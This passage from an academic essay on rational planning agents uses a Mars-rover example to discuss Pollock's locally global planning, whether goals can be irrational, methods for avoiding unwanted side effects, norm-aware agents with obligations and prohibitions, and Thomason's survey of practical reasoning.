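Pollock gives another reason to doubt that agents can know when they have found the best plan. An agent in a complicated world has to reason about its surroundings as well as its actions, and in general no procedure can guarantee that such reasoning will finish. The agent therefore has to act before its reasoning is complete, using the best plan it has found so far. This seems right for his explorer, but not for a rover that only has to compare 65 ways of combining four jobs.

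His argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion better than it supports his own. Optimal plans may well exist for many real agents, but rationality can't require an agent to find them. The instruction to run the most preferred feasible plan is still reasonable if it means the best combination of plans the planner has found so far. If it means the best of all possible plans, only agents facing restricted problems can be sure of obeying it.

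### Locally global planning

Pollock's alternative is *locally global planning*. The agent makes plans locally, for one or a few goals, but judges them globally, by their effect on everything else it intends to do. It merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*, M, which is much smaller than a universal plan. Thirty plans with ten instructions each make a master plan of 300 instructions, with none for situations that the thirty plans don't cover.

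The agent evaluates a possible change, C, by how much it would add to the expected value of the master plan:

marginal expected value of C = EV(M after the change) − EV(M)

A change can remove old plans, add new ones, or do both at once. A robot truck that intends to fill up at one petrol station and then learns of a cheaper one has to add the new plan and delete the old one together, since it can fill its tank only once. On Pollock's principle, making a change is rational exactly when its marginal expected value is positive. The procedure is a loop:

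1. Start with an empty master plan.
2. Think of a change.
3. Estimate its marginal expected value.
4. Make the change if the value is positive.
5. Go back to step 2.

The loop never ends, and when the time comes to act, the agent follows its current master plan. This differs from satisficing because the agent replaces even a good enough plan if it finds a better one.

The office robot's endless series of better plans is no longer a problem. The robot can adopt the delivery to office 1, worth 10, because that is better than doing nothing. When it thinks of recharging, it adds that to form a master plan worth 15. The possibility of adding another errand gives it a reason to keep improving its plan, but not to reject the plan it has.

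The rover with the worn drill can use the same procedure. Suppose that planning takes no battery and that the rover happens to consider these changes in order:

| Change | Master plan if adopted | Hours | Expected value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add G1 | G1 | 6 | 1 | +1 |
| Add G3 | G1, G3 | 10 | 7 | +6 |
| Replace G1 with G2 | G2, G3 | 9 | 14 | +7 |
| Add G4 | G2, G3, G4 | 10 | 17 | +3 |

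It adopts all four changes and arrives at the best set without ever listing the sets.

The agent can also plan for goals it doesn't have yet. Pollock's example is a traveller who carries a gun in tiger country although no tiger is in sight. The agent multiplies the value the goal would have by the probability that the goal will arise. If reaching shelter in a sandstorm is worth 100 points to the rover, and there is a 5% chance of a storm, then knowing where to shelter might be worth 5 points. If the rover could find a shelter in one hour, and could not reach one otherwise, it should give up G4, worth 3 points, to look for one.

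Pollock makes four assumptions to let this work without replanning everything. The agent's first, crude plans usually have a positive expected value. Merging two plans usually gives a plan worth the sum of the two. The agent can detect the exceptions with a manageable amount of reasoning, and it can often repair them with small changes, such as reordering steps. He offers these assumptions as defaults that hold until the agent has a reason to think otherwise, and he calls his ideas for a working system tentative.

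The second assumption is the doubtful one for an agent with more goals than resources. Once the rover has committed its whole battery, every further job interferes with one it already intends to do. The values of plans add up only while there is time to spare, and reordering the jobs doesn't create more time. So a busy agent will gain little from adding plans, and will have to make most of its improvements by replacing plans it already has.

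### Can the agent get stuck?

The procedure can also miss the best set because it exchanges only one job for another at a time. Suppose someone repairs the drill, so that job 1 is certain to succeed, and the rover considers the same four changes. It adds G1 and G3, for a total of 16. Replacing G1 with G2 would now lower the total to 14, so it rejects that change. G4 doesn't fit. No other addition, deletion or one-for-one exchange helps, so the rover stays at 16, one point below the best set. To reach the best set, it would have to drop G1 and add both G2 and G4 in a single change. If it had started with G2, it could have reached 17 just by adding G3 and G4.

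Pollock's principle allows the change that the rover missed, which has the same form as replacing the overloaded trip with two separate ones. A change can replace any part of the master plan, or all of it, so if a better master plan exists, some permitted change leads to it. The rover gets stuck only because of how it picks the changes to consider. Pollock suggests that an agent start from a new local plan and look at which adopted plans it interferes with. Starting from a plan for G2, the rover would consider giving up G1 and see a loss of two points. It would find the gain only if it also considered using the spare hour for G4.

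A rover that stays at 16 is irrational under the axiom that demands the most beneficial set of intentions, but not under Pollock's principle, because it has made every change it knew to be an improvement. His principle seems too lenient, though, if the rover had plenty of time and never considered exchanging one job for two. With twenty goals, ten of them adopted, there are only 450 such exchanges to check, compared with more than a million possible sets. If checking the exchanges takes little time and often reveals a better plan, a program that ignores them is poorly designed by the standard of bounded optimality, even if it loses only one point on a particular day.

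The principle also permits any improvement, even when the agent knows of a larger one that the smaller one would block. A rover that intends only G3 may add G4 and gain three points, although it could have gained ten by adding G1 and has no room for both. Pollock does say that the better of two plans the agent might add is the one that adds more value, so the agent should at least compare the changes it has already thought of. He leaves the question of how long it should keep looking for others to a fuller theory.

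## What the definition leaves out

Pollock's agent can keep improving its plans indefinitely, but it measures every improvement by the goals it already has and never evaluates whether those goals are worth achieving. If the rover's operators mistyped a command and made "drive in circles for six hours" its most important goal, then under strict priority the rover would plan the circles efficiently, give up G2 and G4 for them, and count as fully rational.

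### Can a goal be irrational?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits everything else he wants and believes, but that doesn't settle whether he ought to press it. On a *desire-based theory*, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires, so he ought to press it. On a *value-based theory*, what people ought to do depends on what is worth achieving, so presumably he ought not to.

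A ranked agenda with a planner and a scheduler deals only with how well an agent's actions serve its goals. Philosophers call taking suitable means to one's ends *instrumental rationality*, and some hold that practical rationality covers nothing else. They often cite David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. According to *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024), the view is attractive because psychologists can find out what people want, so nobody has to explain how there could be facts about what is worth wanting.

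However, "take the necessary means to your ends" is itself a standard that applies to people whether or not they care about it. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that someone who doubts that objective standards exist needs a reason to exempt this one. Hume may not have exempted it. He held that only beliefs can be reasonable or unreasonable, so many philosophers now read him as a sceptic about all practical reason.

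The instrumental standard also seems to imply that having an end always gives people a reason to take the means, so anyone could acquire a reason to drive in circles just by deciding to do it. One reply is that the standard only requires the agent to either take the necessary means or give up the end, and doesn't settle which. The definition of a rational act is easiest to defend in the same way. It implies that the rover can't rationally keep driving in circles at the top of its agenda and then ignore it, but not that the rover ought to drive in circles.

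Instrumentalists can still criticise a goal by comparing it with the agent's other goals. For example, a person's desire for leisure may get in the way of professional success that they value more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a smoker who wants health above all but intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette. Lighting it fits that intention but conflicts with his desires as a whole. A ranked agenda applies this kind of criticism automatically, because a goal that conflicts with more important ones loses its place in the schedule. Under strict priority, however, a goal can be criticised only for conflicting with goals ranked above it. If the circles are at the top, they stay there however many real jobs they displace. A set of worthless goals that don't conflict with each other would also pass the test.

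Some philosophers therefore discount desires that rest on false beliefs, or that wouldn't survive calm and well-informed reflection. This would exclude the mistyped command, which the operators would withdraw as soon as they saw it, but it might not exclude the madman's desire, since he may know all the relevant facts. Discounting his desire because it is monstrous requires a standard that doesn't depend on what he wants, and instrumentalists try to do without such a standard.

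The definition also leaves open which desires belong on the agenda. A thirty-year-old may not care about having a pension at seventy, though she will care at seventy. An agenda that contains only her current goals leaves the pension out. Some versions of the theory count all the desires a person will have over a lifetime, but Wallace and Kiesewetter consider this an unstable compromise. If it doesn't matter *when* somebody has a desire, it is hard to explain why it should matter *who* has it, and if that doesn't matter either, the agenda would have to include other people's goals.

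### Reasoning about ends

Other philosophers, such as Richardson (1994) in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, argue that people can reason about what to want, not only about how to get it. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* develops one way of doing this from Aristotle, in which the agent makes a general end more specific by choosing the version that fits best with all its other ends.

Suppose a doctor wants to be a devoted parent and also to run a busy clinic, but no week has enough hours for both. If she ranked the two goals, she would sacrifice the lower one. She might instead conclude that being a devoted parent requires being home every evening but not attending every school event, and then find that she has time for both. Similarly, the rover's operators might decide that two samples from the ridge would serve the purpose of job 1 as well as three. If the job then took five hours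 instead of six, the rover could do jobs 1 and 2. The scheduler could not have found this solution, because it takes the content of G1 as fixed.

An agent could remove any conflict by redefining a demanding goal as an easy one. For example, it might redefine "study the ridge" as "look at the ridge for a minute". Requiring the best fit among all the agent's ends prevents some of this, since the operators also want data good enough to publish. But worthless ends can fit together perfectly, so fit has the same weakness as the instrumentalist's comparison of goals.

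Elijah Millgram thinks agents can get new ends from experience, rather than only from the ends they already have. In his example, Michelle brings a dying tree back to life and discovers that she enjoys the challenge. She can then take up similar projects. Millgram considers this a practical counterpart of induction, which draws general conclusions from particular observations. He thinks people need it because they keep meeting situations in which their old aims are of little use.

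An instrumentalist can reply that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and has merely learned a new way to get it, which is ordinary induction about means. That is right if pleasure is her goal, but if she takes the pleasure as evidence that reviving trees is worth doing, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, then she has learned something about ends.

Millgram also argues against the instrumentalists' starting point, which Shemmer (2020), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, identifies as the claim that desires give reasons by themselves, with no independent fact behind them. If that were so, it would be puzzling that people can't desire things at will. If they could, someone who failed to get a job could decide to want to be unemployed. The usual explanation for why they can't is that people want things because they see something good in them, which suggests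 that the reasons don't begin with the desire.

*Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, Millgram's dissertation, attributes the popularity of instrumentalism mainly to an apparent lack of clear alternatives, and sets out three. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams went further and held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On their view, working out which actions would lead to which results is a theoretical question, so a planner would do no practical reasoning.

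The best defence of the definition is that reviewing goals is itself an activity that takes time, so the agent can put "reconsider whether G1 is worth doing" on its agenda and schedule it. But this settles only when the agent thinks about its goals, not what it should conclude. That is acceptable for the rover, because its operators can do the rest of the thinking, but a person has no operators to do it for them.

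### Side effects that no goal mentions

Even a sensible agenda covers only what someone thought to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical college whose policy badly needs improving, but where every change requires a unanimous vote and one old don always votes no. A planner whose only goal was the reform, and whose list of actions included murder, would return killing him as a valid plan, and would prefer it to years of persuasion if it used fewer resources.

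Real side effects are usually less dramatic. Apart from its goals and the cost of the plan, a classical planner is indifferent to what its actions change. Suppose the rover can reach the ridge by three routes. The shortest runs over wheel tracks from an earlier visit, and another crosses a patch of smooth sand. Scientists may or may not want to study the tracks or the sand later, but nobody has told the rover. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, its options are:

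| Route | Hours for job 1 | Best set in ten hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the old tracks | 5 | G1, G2 | 12 |
| Across the sand | 6 | G1, G3 | 10 |
| Around both | 7 | G1, G4 | 9 |

An ordinary planner would drive over the tracks. In 2018, Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed that an agent should instead change only what its user has permitted. Their agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must leave alone, and those the user has never mentioned. It treats the last group as forbidden until it has asked. Without asking, the rover would go around both features and score 9.

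Questions take up the user's time, so the agent may ask about only a limited number of features. It can ignore any feature that no good plan would change. To choose among the rest, it uses *minimax regret*. The regret of a question is the value the agent loses by not knowing the answers to the others, and the agent picks the question whose worst-case regret is smallest. Suppose the rover may ask one question. If it asks about the tracks, the worst case is that the tracks are off limits but the sand isn't. Because it doesn't know about the sand, it scores 9 when it could have scored 10, a regret of 1. If it asks about the sand, the worst case is that the sand is off limits but the tracks aren't. It then scores 9 instead of 12, a regret of 3, so it should ask about the tracks.

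The same researchers later considered agents that can't achieve their goal without changing something the user hasn't mentioned. Such an agent aims to ask as few questions as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for questions. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalise an agent for making situations unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing. Sandhya Saisubramanian, Ece Kamar and Shlomo Zilberstein have the agent learn about harmful side effects from human feedback or its own exploration. The agent puts its assigned task first and avoiding side effects second, but the designer lets it lose a fixed amount of value on the task to do less harm. If the rover had learned that driving over the tracks and the sand was harmful, and its operators allowed a loss of three points, it would go around both.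 Toryn Klassen and colleagues define side effects by their impact on other agents' ability to achieve their goals. They then turn the problem into finding a lowest-cost plan, much as Keyder and Geffner did with soft goals.

So the definition doesn't have to change to cover side effects. The operators can add goals to leave things as they were, or make permission a condition of feasibility. But all these methods need a model that includes the side effect. If the rover can't represent the difference between smooth and disturbed sand, it can't ask permission to disturb the sand or penalize plans that do. Even with such a model, scientists might accept losing either the tracks or the sand, but not both, and the rover can't learn this by asking for permission one feature at a time.

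### Obligations and prohibitions on the agenda

Killing the don is a side effect, but it is also wrong, and nothing described so far gives an agent duties. Batali left ethics out of his theory of rational action. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, show how to put duties on the agenda alongside goals. Their language, N-2APL, is for BDI agents that belong to an organisation with rules, and it has a scheduler much like that of AgentSpeak(RT).

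An *obligation* requires the agent to bring about some state by a deadline, and a *prohibition* forbids it to bring about some state. Each has a sanction for violations. For example, a conference obliges a reviewer to return a review before the organisers notify the authors, and puts late reviewers on a blacklist. A prohibition might forbid submitting papers of more than eight pages, and any paper that breaks the limit is rejected. The agent adds an obligation and its deadline to its goals. It stores prohibitions separately and checks whether any plan would have a forbidden result. The priority of either kind of norm depends on how important it is to the agent to avoid the sanction.

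The scheduler goes down the list as in AgentSpeak(RT), but it also drops any plan that breaks a prohibition ranked higher than the plan's goal. Suppose the rover has an obligation to spend one hour relaying data for another spacecraft, and must finish by hour 2. Or suppose it has no such obligation, but job 1 would take it across ground its operators have declared off limits.

| Norm | Rank | What the rover does | Norm kept? |
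|---|---|---|---|
| Relay the data | Between G1 and G2 | Relay, G1, G4 | Yes |
| Relay the data | Below G4 | G1, G3 | No |
| Stay off the ground | Above G1 | G2, G3, G4 | Yes |
| Stay off the ground | Between G1 and G2 | G1, G3 | No |

Alechina and colleagues call an agent *social* if it ranks all its obligations above its own goals, and *selfish* if it does the reverse. Most agents would be somewhere in between. A reviewer might put reviews for a major conference above most other work but below a family emergency.

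Alechina and colleagues keep the rules in N-2APL simple because the scheduler has to be fast. For instance, prohibitions never expire. One that did, such as "don't transmit before hour 3", would give the agent a reason to postpone a job, and earliest deadline first might no longer be the right order. They prove that finding a suitable schedule becomes intractable when prohibitions can expire.

*Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) describes a related system, N-Jason, whose agents can also respond to norms their programmers didn't foresee, provided they already have a plan that does what the norm requires. If a plan has the same priority as the prohibition it breaks, the N-Jason scheduler rejects the plan, whereas the N-2APL scheduler allows it.

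### Is a prohibition only a price?

A natural objection is that if an agent will break a rule for a good enough reason, the rule only attaches a sanction to an action and doesn't prohibit it. The agent uses its ranking to decide when breaking the rule is worth the sanction. Alechina and colleagues suggest this reading when they explain that the agent wants to avoid sanctions and has no preference for meeting its obligations as such.

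*The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (Thomason, 2016) describes a case from an American engineering society that shows why this matters. Engineer P, a senior official in a state highway department, wanted to join a private firm. State law required officials like him to wait a year before taking a position with any firm that did business with the department. He learned from a lawyer that he would almost certainly face prosecution if he became an executive at the firm, so he joined it as an "independent contractor" instead. The society's ethics board judged his conduct unethical. Thomason suggests that Engineer P may have considered ethics, but only as one factor alongside salary and location.

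Engineer P reasoned as a norm-aware agent would. He cared about the law because of the sanction, so once he found a plan that avoided the sanction, he had no reason to respect the law's purpose. An N-2APL agent whose prohibition was written as "don't become an employee of the firm" would also allow the contractor plan, since the plan doesn't have the forbidden result.

N-2APL agents choose by strict priority, so no number of less important goals can justify breaking a prohibition, and if the prohibition is at the top of the list, nothing can. In the table, the rover that ranks the prohibition above G1 would stay off the ground even if crossing it made a hundred lesser jobs possible. "Price" therefore isn't quite the right word for how these agents treat a prohibition, because someone who can pay a price can usually pay it for many small benefits added together.

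One could instead make every prohibition absolute. In the logic of Governatori and colleagues, norms filter an agent's intentions, and a social agent never knowingly commits to anything forbidden. In one example, John is confined to his home and the law forbids visiting him, so Alice moves to the next option on her list and visits her parents. But if every option on her list were forbidden, the filter would leave her with no intention, even though staying where she is may also break a rule.

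Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues address that situation in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, published in 2016. Their agent has a ranked list of ethical principles and rules that determine when an action breaks each one. If it has a plan that breaks no principles, it chooses that plan. Otherwise it ranks its plans by the principles they would break, with the most serious counting most. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is losing power and can come down on a crowded beach, in a field of cattle or in an empty car park. If harming people is worse than harming animals, and harming animals is worse than damaging property, it should choose the car park.

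Dennis and colleagues used formal verification, a method of proving that a program always behaves as specified, to show that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. The proof depends on those beliefs and on the principles, but can't show that either is correct. Like other strict priorities, the ranking also handles uncertainty poorly. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that somebody was asleep in a parked car, the programmer would have to decide whether landing there counts as harming people. If it does, the aircraft might kill the cattle to avoid a negligible risk.

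Some prohibitions must therefore give way, at least when every option breaks one, but giving way doesn't reduce a prohibition to a penalty the agent may accept in exchange for doing the act. The reason for its rank is what matters. A prohibition ranked only by its penalty loses its force whenever the agent can escape the penalty, as Engineer P did. If the rank instead reflects how bad the act is, the agent has a reason to avoid the act even when nobody would find out. N-2APL's scheduler would work equally well with ranks based on how bad the acts are, so the objection is to where its designers get the ranks, not to how the agent uses them.

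Breaking a prohibition can also create a new duty, whereas a customer who has paid owes nothing more. Governatori and colleagues represent some duties as chains. For example, drivers have a duty not to cause damage. If they do, they must pay compensation, and if they don't pay, they face foreclosure. Compensation is second best, and paying it doesn't make the damage permissible. An agent with a flat list of norms would need a separate rule to create the second duty when it breaks the first.

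### Reasoning that is neither planning nor scheduling

Thomason tells the story of Engineer P in a survey of attempts to formalise practical reasoning, by which he means all reasoning about what to do. He thinks most theories cover only a small part of it. He begins with sixteen everyday examples, from ordering a meal to playing football, and derives from them six kinds of conclusion that an agent may need to reach. The right-hand column below compares these with the procedure of agenda, planner and scheduler.

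| What the agent works out | Where it comes from in the procedure |
|---|---|
| Goals | Mostly given |
| Plans and subgoals | The planner |
| Preferences, after weighing trade-offs and risks | Given |
| Intentions: what to commit to and roughly when | The scheduler |
| Which plan to carry out right now | The scheduler |
| Adjustments in the middle of an activity | Rescheduling, in part |

Planning is the best understood of the six, though this understanding took a long time to develop. Thomason recounts that in 1966 the philosopher Anthony Kenny studied an argument from Aristotle in which a doctor wants to heal a man. Balancing the man's humours would heal him, heating him would balance them, and rubbing him would heat him, so the doctor decides to rub him. The argument is deductively invalid, because there may be other ways to heat the man. Georg Henrik von Wright made it valid by assuming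 that each step is the *only* way to achieve the next. But this assumption is usually false, and it removes the choice between means that makes such reasoning worth studying. Researchers in artificial intelligence made progress by dropping the requirement that the conclusion follow deductively and treating the problem as a search for a plan.

Thomason argues that preferences, too, can result from reasoning. A hiker who has forgotten her rain gear expects to get wet, and to stay wet unless she goes home. She doesn't want to stay wet or to give up, and she has no existing ranking of the two, so she has to form one. Organisations have the same problem. A factory scheduler has to meet delivery dates, keep the machines busy, finish work quickly and avoid disruption. The sales staff care most about delivery dates and the production managers about other goals, and Thomason doubts that anyone could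 combine all four into one consistent measure of value.

The definition also leaves out how an agent notices that a decision is needed. Suppose a woman working in her garden begins to feel hot, hears the telephone, or sees smoke coming from a window of her house. Each should interrupt her, but only the smoke should make her run. Norman and Long's alarms can prompt an agent to consider a goal it already has, and a filter override can react to events its designers listed, but neither explains how she recognises that smoke is relevant to her goals. The opposite case, in which an agent has a free moment and must find something worthwhile to do, has had even less attention, and Thomason knew of no useful work on it.

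Before planning can start, somebody also has to decide what the problem is. An agent that wants to get to the airport knows thousands of facts and can perform thousands of actions, but its planner needs only the few that are relevant. In the rover's case, engineers made that selection when they wrote down its actions and their effects. Decision theorists call this task the *small worlds problem*, and Thomason admits he has little to say about solving it. Interpreting a vague goal is part of the same task. When an architect turns a client's wish for a comfortable house into drawings, the drawings become the builder's goals, so the architect has reasoned her way to new goals.

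One can try to fit all this into the definition by adding tasks to the agenda, such as "look around every ten minutes" or "ask the operators what they mean by *explore*". Asking is a good way to handle a vague request, and Zhang and colleagues' agent does it for side effects. Adding tasks helps less with noticing, because a scheduled look around is useful only if the agent can already tell which of the things it sees matter, and the schedule can't provide that ability.

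Habit is easier to accommodate. Most people crack an egg into a bowl without thinking, although researchers who tried to formalise the task found that it requires a surprising amount of common-sense knowledge. A table tennis player has no time to compare plans. Such actions don't come from a planner, but they resemble Batali's wired-in responses, and bounded optimality still applies to them indirectly. A habit is rational if an agent does better overall with it than without it. By this test, cracking eggs automatically is rational and smoking out of habit isn't, even though neither involves deliberation.

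Thomason concludes that no adequate logic of practical reasoning exists yet, but that the materials for one are now available, largely thanks to artificial intelligence. Richardson, in a passage that Garver quotes in a review of Richardson's book, denies that practical reasoning can usefully be formalised as having a logic of its own. They may disagree less than it seems, because Thomason wants a model of the agent that uses different methods for different kinds of conclusion, rather than a single system of deduction. Such methods already exist for planning, but Thomason says he knows of no one who has formalised the reasoning involved in choosing ends, which is Richardson's subject.
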